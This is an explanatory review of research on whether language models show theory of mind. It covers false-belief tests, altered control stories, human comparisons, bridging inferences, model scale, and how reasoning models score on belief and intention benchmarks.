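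Shapira and colleagues also used ToMi, a set of automatically generated stories in which small additions and omissions decide whether a character's belief is true or false. They rewrote the questions for 30 of these stories as unfinished sentences, to match Kosinski's format. Davinci-003 and GPT-4 had each scored 87% on Kosinski's stories, but they answered every question correctly for only 21% and 52% of the ToMi stories, respectively, not counting questions about nested beliefs. Shapira and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models recognised the Sally-Anne pattern in Kosinski's stories without any general understanding. The gap probably has other causes too, since ToMi's machine-written stories are harder to follow and one wrong answer fails the whole story.

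ChatGPT failed a true-belief control in one example from their paper, inspired by ToMi. Natalie and Michal are in the same room, and Natalie puts a ring in box A. Michal then moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness Michal moving the ring". Nothing in the story indicates that she left or looked away. ChatGPT's explanation added a detail from the standard story that would have made its answer correct.

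Another of their test sets, which comes closer to testing intention, contains 22 stories with a faux pas and 22 matched stories without one. In one example, a guest tells his hosts that he likes all cakes except apple pie, without realising that they have baked one. If they had made a cheesecake, the same remark would be harmless. The guest means no offence in either case, so the alteration changes the effect of his remark but not his intention. GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions correctly, but it got all four questions about a story right for only 27% of the stories, less than the 30% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The four questions also cover plain facts and the speaker's knowledge, so this score does not show how often GPT-4 mistook an accident for an insult.

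All of these models are now obsolete. Before Pi and colleagues could run their follow-up experiments, OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-3.5 they were using. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that newer models passed most new stories of the kinds Ullman used, even with a transparent container and a false label. The newer models still failed nearly all of the transfer stories with transparent containers or with "on" in place of "in".

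### Rules that would produce these errors

A model could make many of these mistakes by following a simple rule. The table compares davinci-003's answers to Ullman's first questions with the answers that four such rules would give. The last column covers the controls in which the label is accurate.

| Rule | Transparent bag; Sam cannot read | Trusted friend; Sam's own label | The four cat stories | Accurate label |
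|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character believes the label | chocolate | chocolate | no prediction | true contents |
| The character looks where the object was first | no prediction | no prediction | first place | no prediction |
| The character is mistaken | chocolate | chocolate | first place | wrong contents |
| Name the last contents or place in the story | popcorn | chocolate | second place | usually the true contents |
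| **Davinci-003's answer** | chocolate | chocolate | first place | usually the true contents |

The rule "the character is mistaken" predicts all eight of Ullman's results, but it also predicts that models will attribute a false belief to someone who reads an accurate label, which they seldom did. The label rule and the first-place rule, each applied to one kind of story, together match the whole bottom row.

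The first-place rule concerns where the object was first, which is not always the place the text mentions first. The cat story begins by listing what is in the room, and it lists the box before the basket. A model that picked the first container mentioned would have correctly answered "box". To answer "basket", davinci-003 had to identify at least where John had put the cat.

Jones and colleagues describe a set of 192 stories, made up of 12 basic stories in 16 versions each, that separates such rules. The versions vary whether the character knows the object has been moved, which location the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence says what the character thinks or only where she goes. A model that always names the first-mentioned location, or always names the object's original location, will be right half the time.

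Shapira and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might acquire these habits. First, people rarely write down the obvious, such as that someone correctly believes what she can see, so the training text may favour surprising continuations. Second, a model trained to follow instructions may assume that every detail matters and so give the false label too much weight. This resembles the suggestion that older children fail true-belief controls because they suspect a trick. But this assumption doesn't explain by itself why GPT-4 did worse than davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Third, they suggest that models favour whatever the story mentions last, which could help with accurate labels. As the table shows, that rule would have given the right answer for the transparent bag and for all four cat stories.

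Some of the results do not fit any of the four rules. Under a fixed rule that the character believes the label, davinci-003 would have answered "chocolate" to both questions about the transparent bag, but it answered "popcorn" to one of them, at least with a single space. GPT-3.5 got only 46% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, although a model that always named the first location should have done well on them. A model may have several such tendencies, and the wording of the story and the question may affect which one it follows.

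GPT-4's scores on the transfer stories are the hardest to explain with a simple rule. If it had always named the first place, it would have scored zero on all four kinds of altered story. But it was usually right when someone told the character about the move, and right about two-thirds of the time about the person who had moved the object. It scored zero only on the two kinds in which the character has to see the object for himself when he returns. These scores better fit a rule that a character believes whatever he last did, saw happen or heard about, and learns nothing by looking around the room. A model that followed this rule would keep track of much of what the character knows. But the rule doesn't explain why GPT-4 also did badly when a character had written the false label himself, since someone who has just filled a bag with popcorn knows what is in it without looking.

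## Whether the altered stories are hard for other reasons

A language model that gets the story about the transparent bag wrong might still understand beliefs, just as someone who can multiply may get 47 × 86 wrong if she has to do it in her head while people are talking. To answer correctly, the model also has to know what transparent plastic is and work out that Sam will notice the popcorn while reading the label. If it fails at either, it may give the same wrong answer as a model that doesn't understand beliefs at all.

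### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Psychologists have long had this argument about children. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes two camps. Empiricists think that children acquire the concept of belief at around age four, when they start to pass false-belief tasks. Nativists think that younger children already have the concept but fail because the task requires more attention and self-control than they have.

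Bloom and German pointed out that the Sally-Anne task requires children to remember two locations. This is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the ability it is meant to test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish auxiliary demands from ordinary difficulty. Using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand, because the child must also understand the wording.

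Hu and Frank tested whether these demands hurt weaker models more by giving 13 open models the same problems in more and less demanding forms. In the less demanding grammar test, they checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding one, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical, so the model also had to understand the question. Models generally did better without the question, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. Hu and Frank found the same pattern when models predicted the last word of a passage and when they completed number patterns. On trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer, the effect of model size on the gap was not statistically significant.

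These experiments did not involve theory of mind, and they varied how the researchers asked a question, not what happened in a story. Their main finding also fits poorly with the results on altered stories. If the alterations mainly added demands, they should have hurt weaker models most, but GPT-4 did far worse than the much weaker davinci-002 on Shapira and colleagues' transfer stories with transparent containers. A model that struggles with an extra demand might fall back on the familiar answer, which would explain why GPT-4 was wrong every time. But this does not easily explain why the stronger model would struggle more. GPT-4 probably did worse because it had learned the standard pattern more firmly.

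Ullman, who wrote the original altered stories, nevertheless takes auxiliary demands seriously. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, just as it can pass one for such reasons. If a model failed the popcorn story because it didn't know what "transparent" meant, or couldn't apply the idea to a social situation, they would hesitate to conclude that it lacked theory of mind. They expect this problem to get worse as models improve, because testers will need more complicated stories to make them fail, and those stories bring more auxiliary demands.

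Hu and colleagues think that putting a scene into words can itself mislead. A child who watches dolls act out a story can ignore a detail, but a reader tends to assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason. Hu and colleagues give the example of a version of the transparent-bag story which adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. Anyone watching the scene would take that for granted, but a reader might take it as a hint that Sam has to rely on the label.

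They recommend that testers list the auxiliary demands of each test, add controls for them, and measure how people do instead of assuming a perfect score. They make an exception for products that could harm their users. The developer of such a product may want to know whether the model handles the most complicated situations, whatever the reason for its failures.

### How people did on the altered stories

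Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this on people after a reviewer asked them to try altered stories. The reviewer's example appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the study. Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth thinks about taking the tickets out, but she moves them to the front pocket only after Anna returns. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that developmental psychologists skimming the text might make the same mistake because they had seen so many similar stories.

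For their control study, Strachan and colleagues took three unexpected-transfer stories and wrote five versions of each. One was the standard version, and the other four had the changes Ullman had made to the story about the cat. They recruited 757 people and gave each person a single version, so about 50 people read each of the 15. The models answered each version 15 times, in separate chats.

People tended to fail two of the four altered versions, the one with transparent containers and the one with "on" in place of "in". Strachan and colleagues plot the scores without giving exact numbers, but they say people were likely to answer that the character would look where she had left the object. GPT-4 failed both of these versions and also one that people handled better, in which the person who moves the object announces the move beforehand. Hu and colleagues add that models still did significantly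 worse than people on the altered stories.

Strachan and colleagues noticed that, in both versions that people failed, the character can learn of the move only after she comes back. In the other two, she already has the relevant belief before she returns. People may have followed the familiar script without updating her belief at the end, or they may not have thought about what she could see.

The wording may also cause some of the failures. In one transparent version, Lucy leaves a carton of juice in a plastic box, and Mia moves it to a glass-fronted cabinet. Lucy then returns to the kitchen, and the question is where she will look for the juice. A reader could reasonably take this to mean where Lucy will go first, before she has noticed the carton, especially since the story includes the line that she "doesn't know what happened in the kitchen when she was away". Someone who understood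 Lucy's mind perfectly could still answer "in the box". But ambiguous wording does not explain all of the models' mistakes. Davinci-003 also gave the wrong answer when Ullman asked where John *thinks* the cat is, even in a version where John looks carefully around the room.

The word "trivial" can mean that a change is small or that it is easy to deal with. All of Ullman's changes are small, but two of them are evidently not easy for people. In their reply to the reviewer, Strachan and colleagues warn against confusing what people "ought to" find trivial with what is actually trivial. The people who failed these two versions presumably have a theory of mind, so failing them is not enough to show that a model lacks one. But people's failures are not evidence that the model has one either, since a hurried reader and GPT-4 could give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

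The version with the announcement is more informative because people handled it. Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her. GPT-4 failed this version, though it had often passed Kosinski's control in which Mark phones John to say that the cat is now in the box. One difference is that Mark reports something he has already done, while Mia only says what she intends to do. GPT-4 may have failed to use Mia's intention to work out what Lucy would believe.

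A simpler explanation is that Lucy's story still includes the sentence about her not knowing what happened in the kitchen, which seems to conflict with the text message. GPT-4 may have given that sentence more weight than people did. Researchers could test this by removing only that sentence.

The study also doesn't show how people would do on the popcorn story. Pi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people struggle with transparent containers that have false labels, but all three of its stories were about objects that someone had moved.

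### Making one inference explicit at a time

Pi and colleagues looked for exactly where models go wrong on the false-label stories. In one, a transparent container holds ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted. To complete the sentence "She loves eating" with "ice cream" or "jam", the model has to work out what Anna likes from what she believes she has found. Random guessing would get half of these right.

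A reader gets from the transparent container to "ice cream" by making several small inferences, namely that anyone can see what is in such a container, that a person reading the label will also look at the container, and that a person who looks will recognise the contents. Pi and colleagues wrote versions of the story that spell out these steps. They tried each version in all 14 of their scenarios and collected 280 answers per model for each version.

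| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks and "recognizes what is inside" | 54% | 90% |
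| Anna reads the label, then looks and "recognizes what it says" | not tested | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks and "visualizes what is inside" | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no significant difference. This suggests that misunderstanding the word was not the main problem, though Pi and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the models understood it. Stating that Anna looks at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score. The order of looking and reading made little difference, so GPT-4 was not simply responding to whichever came last. Both models still chose "jam" more than half the time.

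The largest improvement came from adding that Anna recognises what is inside. GPT-4's score rose to 90%, even though the added words do not mention ice cream. Pi and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, similar to Kosinski's, and GPT-4 solved 11 of the 14 scenarios. GPT-3.5 reached only 54%, barely better than chance, so a missing step about recognition can't fully explain its mistakes.

Pi and colleagues then considered two other explanations for GPT-4's improvement. One is that the extra sentence puts more text between the label and the question, which might weaken the label's influence. To test this, they tried a sentence of the same length in which Anna recognises what the label says, and GPT-4 scored only 27%. The control is imperfect because this sentence draws attention back to the label, and GPT-4 did better when Anna simply looked at the container. But the result shows that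 adding a sentence isn't enough to produce the improvement.

The other possibility was that any mention of Anna's mind would help. When the story said Anna "visualizes" the contents, GPT-4 scored 56%, well above its original 20% but far below 90%. The word is ambiguous, since a person can visualize jam that isn't there. Pi and colleagues designed both checks after seeing their first results, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

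A model could still use a shortcut. Once Anna recognises the contents, her belief is true, so a model can answer correctly by naming what is really in the container. The phrase "what is inside" might prompt it to do that. A better test would have two characters, one who recognises what is inside and another who only hears someone read out the label. A model that was only responding to the phrase would answer "ice cream" for both.

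### Whether the missing step is part of theory of mind

One interpretation of these results is that GPT-4 could reason about Anna's beliefs and tastes all along, and lacked only a bridging inference, a step that a story leaves the reader to fill in. It scored 90%, the same as on Kosinski's original contents tasks. Pi and colleagues also say that their new versions are no more like Kosinski's stories than Shapira and colleagues' versions were, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have improved because the stories looked more familiar. But it could still have learned to associate phrases such as "recognizes what is inside" with the true contents.

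The other conclusion is that the missing step is itself part of theory of mind. Understanding other people largely consists of working out what they know from what they can see, and Bennett proposed to test this in chimpanzees. In ordinary life, nobody tells us that Anna has recognised the ice cream, so we have to infer it. Pi and colleagues agree that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind should be able to make such inferences. They conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching, but less robust than what people do.

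The pattern of scores favours this second conclusion, at least for GPT-4. Hu and Frank describe an auxiliary demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability that the test is meant to measure. Knowing a fact about plastic would be such a demand, but spelling out the fact did not help. GPT-4 did better when the story said where Anna looked and, above all, what she recognised. It seems to have been able to use a fact about someone's mind when the story supplied it, but often failed to work it out from the scene.

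The distinction is not completely clear, because recognising something also depends on what it looks like. Someone who glances at a clear bottle can tell milk from cola, but not water from gin. To predict what Anna will recognise, a reader needs to know what ice cream looks like as well as facts about Anna.

### Keeping track of the story

Longer stories also require the reader to remember who was where, what moved and who heard what. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to separate this task from reasoning about beliefs by having an ordinary computer program keep track of these details.

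The method uses a set of rules for seven actions: moving, opening, closing, grabbing, dropping, asking and telling. Each rule specifies when the action is possible and what it changes. A language model translates the story into a starting situation and a list of these actions. A program then goes through the list, skips any action that is impossible at that point, and records the situation after each step. The language model receives this record and answers the question. If the record is correct and the model still answers wrongly, the error is not due to poor tracking of the situation.

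The table gives results for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on two sets of questions. MMToM-QA is about one person's actions around a home, and MuMa-ToM is about several people who act and talk to each other.

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reasons step by step from the original story | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o also gets a list of the story's events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The program checks the events and records each situation | 88.3% | 88.8% |
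| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Most of the improvement came from turning the story into a list of events, and the program's checking and recording added another nine to eleven percentage points. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these tests mainly because they misread the story or lose track of it.

Scores on MMToM-QA improved most on questions about goals, which are closer to intention than questions about beliefs. With the full method, GPT-4o's score rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on goal questions and from 85.3% to 91.0% on belief questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 51.5% to 89.0% on goals and stayed at about 93% on beliefs. So a low score on goal questions may reflect trouble following a long series of actions, even in a model that can infer a goal from a clear account of them.

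But besides following objects, the program records what each person has seen and heard. This overlaps with the step that GPT-4 often missed in Pi and colleagues' stories. To handle Anna's container, the program would need a rule that people can see into transparent containers, and it would then do much of the reasoning that the altered story was designed to test. Whether the remaining errors are the only real failures of theory of mind therefore depends on whether working out what people have seen counts as part of it.

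Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with the full method, 20 from each set. In 13 of them, the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, the record was correct but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it. The method had already removed most of the tracking errors, so this two-thirds share of reasoning failures can't be applied to GPT-4o's original mistakes. GPT-4o got about 12% of all questions wrong with the full method, so Yi and colleagues estimate that reasoning errors affected roughly 8%. They did not apply the method to Ullman's stories, which are so short that keeping track of events is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

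One of the reasoning errors was about what someone wanted. Karen opens the fridge and then the microwave, where she sees some chips but doesn't take them. GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for chips. Yi and colleagues point out that a person who sees something and leaves it there probably doesn't want it. GPT-4o made this error even though the record included everything it needed to know about what Karen had done and seen.

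## What larger models and reasoning models changed

GPT-4 did much better than davinci-003 on Kosinski's controls, but it did worse than the older davinci-002 when a story had transparent containers. Neither result shows how much size contributes, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size and the models also differ in their training. Researchers need many models whose size and training details are public to separate the effect of size from other differences.

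### Size in 41 open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on the 192 stories that Jones and colleagues describe. Anyone can download and run these models, which came from five families, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out getting snacks. In the true-belief version, David is there when she moves it. The story ends with an unfinished sentence about where David thinks the wine is or where he looks for it.

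For each story, the researchers calculated the log odds by subtracting the log probability of "fridge" from the log probability of "garage". The log odds are positive when the model gives "garage" the higher probability. The researchers counted a model as sensitive to belief if its log odds were reliably higher when the character had missed the move. A model can meet this standard and still answer badly. If its log odds were 2 when David missed the move and 1 when he saw it, the model would be responding to what he saw, but it would answer "garage" both times.

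After a correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to belief. The average model was right 56.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, was associated with about eight percentage points more accuracy. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a reliable difference once the analysis took size into account.

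Size was still only a rough guide to accuracy. The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, beat a version with 32 billion. Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger models, most of them with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to belief, but none beat the 13-billion-parameter model, and their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

In a comparison using the same stories, 613 people each read one. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from story to story. For all 41 models, whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for the model's probabilities. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* that people also respond to how predictable a word is, as "sugar" is after "cream and", so a psychology experiment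 built from sentences may measure predictability by accident. In the false-belief stories, predictability as these models estimate it does not fully explain people's answers.

It may explain one smaller effect. Both people and models named the original place more often when the last sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere than when it said he "looks for" it there. The effect was about as strong in people as in the average model, and it was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones. This supports Kosinski's worry that a word such as "believes" hints that the character is mistaken. Part of a large model's success on false-belief questions may therefore come from the verb.

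These stories include only the simplest true-belief control, in which the character watches the object being moved. A model could therefore still answer all 192 correctly by naming the last place the character saw it.

### New stories on Ullman's pattern

De Haan and colleagues gave newer models one new story for each of Ullman's variations, with two questions per story. They tested three reasoning models: GPT-5 at its high setting, DeepSeek's R1, and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also tested Anthropic's Claude, which can answer with reasoning on or off.

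A response earned one point if its answer and reasoning were both right, and half a point if the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer with a proper explanation. The table adds the scores for the two questions, so the highest score for a story is 2.

| Story | Claude, thinking on | Claude, thinking off | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box with a false label | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
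| A driver who cannot read the road sign | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A friend has said what is in the box | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| The character wrote the false label | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lin phones Adu to say he will move the flower | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The flower's containers are transparent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The flower is on the containers, not in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

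The first five rows are a large improvement on davinci-003, which got 15 of Ullman's 16 questions wrong. In Strachan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had failed a story similar to the phone story, perhaps because of the sentence saying that Lucy doesn't know what happened while she was away. De Haan and colleagues' phone story has nearly the same sentence, and every reasoning model got full marks on it. But as with Ullman's version, a model can succeed by naming the last place Adu heard about, so this is only weak evidence of a grasp of intention.

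Claude scored 10 out of 10 on the first five stories with its thinking on and 7 out of 10 with it off. The size of that gap depends heavily on how one counts half marks, because Claude got six of them with its thinking off and none with it on. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, and added that the label would "override his memory". When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys and got half a point. They asked this follow-up question only when Claude's thinking was off, so it had this chance to reconsider in only one of the two modes.

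With only one story per variation, a single odd phrase can also decide a score. GPT-5 scored zero on a question about the road sign in which Jake wants to drive to Leiden but cannot read. The question asks which way he will turn, but the story doesn't give enough information to answer. In the story about the friend, the question says that Jake "is delighted to find" the box and then asks whether this is true or false. R1 went back and forth over whether to treat his delight as a fact of the story, and got half a point.

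De Haan and colleagues also print an eighth story, which asks where Lin will look for the flower after moving it himself, but they give no scores for it. GPT-4 got about two-thirds of such questions right in Shapira and colleagues' study, so the missing scores would have shown whether newer models had overcome this weakness.

### Whether the failed stories need a mental picture

In the transparent version, Adu puts a flower in a clear plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves it to an aquarium. De Haan and colleagues argue that a reader must picture this scene to notice that Adu will see the flower as soon as he looks towards it. They say a language model could reach the same conclusion from words alone, but only through many steps.

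The wording makes the inference harder than in some of Ullman's stories. In his "on" version, John looks around the room when he returns. Adu only "enters the room", and according to the next sentence he doesn't know what happened there while he was away. The first question, where he will look for the flower, is ambiguous in the same way as the question about Lucy's juice. The second is where he thinks the flower is, and it is unclear whether he has looked yet. People tended to fail both kinds of story in Strachan and colleagues' study, and de Haan and colleagues did not test people on theirs.

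Those human failures count against the mental-picture explanation, since most people can picture a kitchen or an aquarium. The story of the shoe box with the false label also counts against it, because that scene is just as visual, yet Claude with thinking, GPT-5 and R1 got full marks on it. The relevant difference may be that the shoe-box story includes the words "you can see what is inside", while readers of the aquarium story have to work this out. Pi and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 improved greatly when the story stated the missing step.

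Claude's summary of its own reasoning about the "on" story suggests a simpler explanation. In it, Claude lists the events in order, notes that Adu doesn't know about the move, calls the story a "classic false belief task", and concludes that he will look on the chest. The summary doesn't mention what he will see when he walks in. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries can leave out what actually produced an answer. If this one is accurate, though, Claude recognised the familiar story and stopped there, rather than trying to picture the room and getting it wrong. A fairer test would add that Adu looks at the aquarium, with the lights on in some versions and in complete darkness in others.

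De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable, without giving them a new kind of ability. They cite Yue and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning helped models find solutions they could already reach in some of their attempts. This fits the scores, since thinking helped Claude on stories where it already did fairly well and made no difference on the two where it scored zero. To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues suggest giving a model many attempts before its reasoning training and checking whether any of them succeeds. That works for a mathematics problem, but in a story with two containers, ten random guesses will include the right one 99.9% of the time, so testers would also have to check the explanations.

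### A bias towards false beliefs

Reasoning can also make a model more likely to give the standard answer. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested several models on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of the machine-written ToMi stories that Shapira and colleagues used. They scored false-belief and true-belief stories separately. For OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, they also varied the "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers.

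At high reasoning effort, o3-mini got 99.5% of the false-belief stories right, compared with 38.5% for GPT-4o. On the true-belief stories, o3-mini got only 28.5% right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-4o. A tester who used only false-belief stories would have concluded that o3-mini had almost mastered the task.

Psychologists analyse such results by comparing hits with false alarms, because a doctor who calls nearly every patient ill will catch almost all the illness but also alarm many healthy people. Here, a hit means giving the standard false-belief answer to a false-belief story, and a false alarm means giving it to a true-belief story. If every error names the other location, o3-mini at high effort had a hit rate of 99.5% and a false-alarm rate of 71.5% (100 − 28.5). GPT-4o's rates were 38.5% and 19.5%.

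The statistic d′ ("d-prime") is a common measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). For o3-mini, d′ is 2.58 − 0.57, or about 2.0. For GPT-4o, it is −0.29 − (−0.86), or about 0.6. The last two columns of the table are calculations from Kim and colleagues' scores.

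| Model | False-belief stories right | True-belief stories right | Hits minus false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 points | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% | 34 points | 0.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 points | 0.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 29 points | 1.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 points | 2.0 |
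| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 35.5 points | 1.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 46 points | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 36.5 points | 1.0 |

As measured by d′, o3-mini told the two kinds of story apart better than GPT-4o and improved greatly with more effort, though it was also strongly biased towards answering "false belief". But d′ assumes that the model answers "false belief" whenever its evidence for a false belief passes a threshold, and that this evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of story.

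Suppose instead that o3-mini works out the answer for some stories and guesses on the rest. The share it works out is then the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 28% or 29% at every effort level. When guessing, it would answer "false belief" about 48% of the time at low effort and about 99% of the time at high effort. On this account, more reasoning made o3-mini more likely to assume that characters are mistaken, but no better at working out who knew what.

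The scores alone are not enough to choose between these accounts, and one answer can change d′ noticeably when a score is close to 100%. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 stories of each kind. In that case, o3-mini made one mistake on the false-belief stories at high effort, and a second would have lowered its d′ from 2.0 to 1.8. The two measures disagree in the opposite direction for o1. With more effort, its d′ hardly changed, but the difference between its hits and false alarms rose by more than ten points. Researchers could find out which account is right by recording how confident a model is in each answer, which would show how hits and false alarms change together as the threshold moves.

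Faulty stories might explain some of the errors. Kim and colleagues found incoherent stories and wrong answer keys in another test, BigToM. They had people answer 600 of its scenarios again and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. It is not known whether ParaphrasedToMi has similar faults. GPT-3 did the rewording, with some filtering by hand, and a clumsy paraphrase could easily hide whether someone had left the room. But faults alone would not explain why the same model did much worse on the same true-belief stories at high effort than at low effort. More reasoning would also have to change how the model read the unclear stories, for instance by leading it to assume that a character who isn't mentioned is absent. GPT-4o's score of 80.5% doesn't prove that the stories are sound either, because a model that usually names the object's real location will do well on true-belief stories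 whatever their quality.

Kim and colleagues also developed a method called thought-tracing, which gave more balanced results. A language model goes through the story step by step and writes down what a character perceives. It proposes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking and weighs each by how well it explains what the character does next. It drops unlikely hypotheses and summarises the rest at the end. With this summary added to the story, GPT-4o got 84.5% of false-belief and 67.5% of true-belief stories right, a difference of 52 points between hits and false alarms. Removing the perception step lowered its average by 16.2 points, while removing the weighing of hypotheses lowered it by 4.2. GPT-4o evidently benefited from having to write down what the character could perceive, which Claude's summary left out.

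### When longer reasoning goes wrong

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three multiple-choice tests to compare reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. HiToM has beliefs nested up to four levels deep and characters who deceive each other, ToMATO is based on conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The cleanest comparisons are within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, because each of these models can answer with or without reasoning. Each cell shows the score without reasoning, followed by the score with it.

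| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

In every pair, the reasoning model scored higher than its counterpart on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, though only slightly lower for OpenAI's models. Results on HiToM were mixed. R1 did especially badly on HiToM's most deeply nested questions, getting 19.6% right, compared with 60.8% for V3.

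Gong and colleagues argue that too much reasoning causes these failures. On HiToM, R1's wrong answers clustered around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its right answers were much shorter. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered its score from 83.8% to 69.3%. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning.

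However, they also limited the output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. English text has roughly four or five characters per token, so the limit falls at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, where R1's errors were concentrated. R1 may have gotten many of those questions wrong because it reached the limit before giving an answer. If so, stopping Qwen3-8B at 1,500 tokens would have helped by leaving room for an answer. The limit could also explain o3's decline if it applied to that model's hidden reasoning. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would show how much of the effect remains.

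Hard questions may also cause both longer answers and more mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that on ParaphrasedToMi, R1 went through an average of 9.7 separate lines of thought in its wrong answers and 6.2 in its right ones. On MMToM-QA, the test about a person's actions around a home, the averages were almost the same, at 6.8 and 6.5.

Gong and colleagues suspected that the answer options were part of the problem. A HiToM question can list 15 containers, and reasoning models often went through the list trying to justify one of them. Removing the options raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to 62.9%. With reasoning turned off, removing them lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.7% to 51.0%. This supports their view that options can divert a reasoning model from working out the answer. Reasoning models may also do better without the list because they write less and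 finish within the limit.

### Beliefs improved more than intentions

Two of these tests also include scores for questions about intention. In one ToMBench question, two children are watching other children play, and one smiles at the other. A model has to choose what the smiling child is trying to do, which it can't work out from a rule about containers.

| Models compared | ToMBench, belief | ToMBench, intention | ToMATO, intention |
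|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 90.9% → 92.3% | 84.7% → 85.6% | 80.5% → 79.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 81.2% → 90.2% | 83.8% → 85.3% | 77.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% → 83.3% | 71.5% → 72.6% | 74.1% → 64.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.6% → 87.2% | 82.4% → 81.8% | 73.5% → 68.9% |

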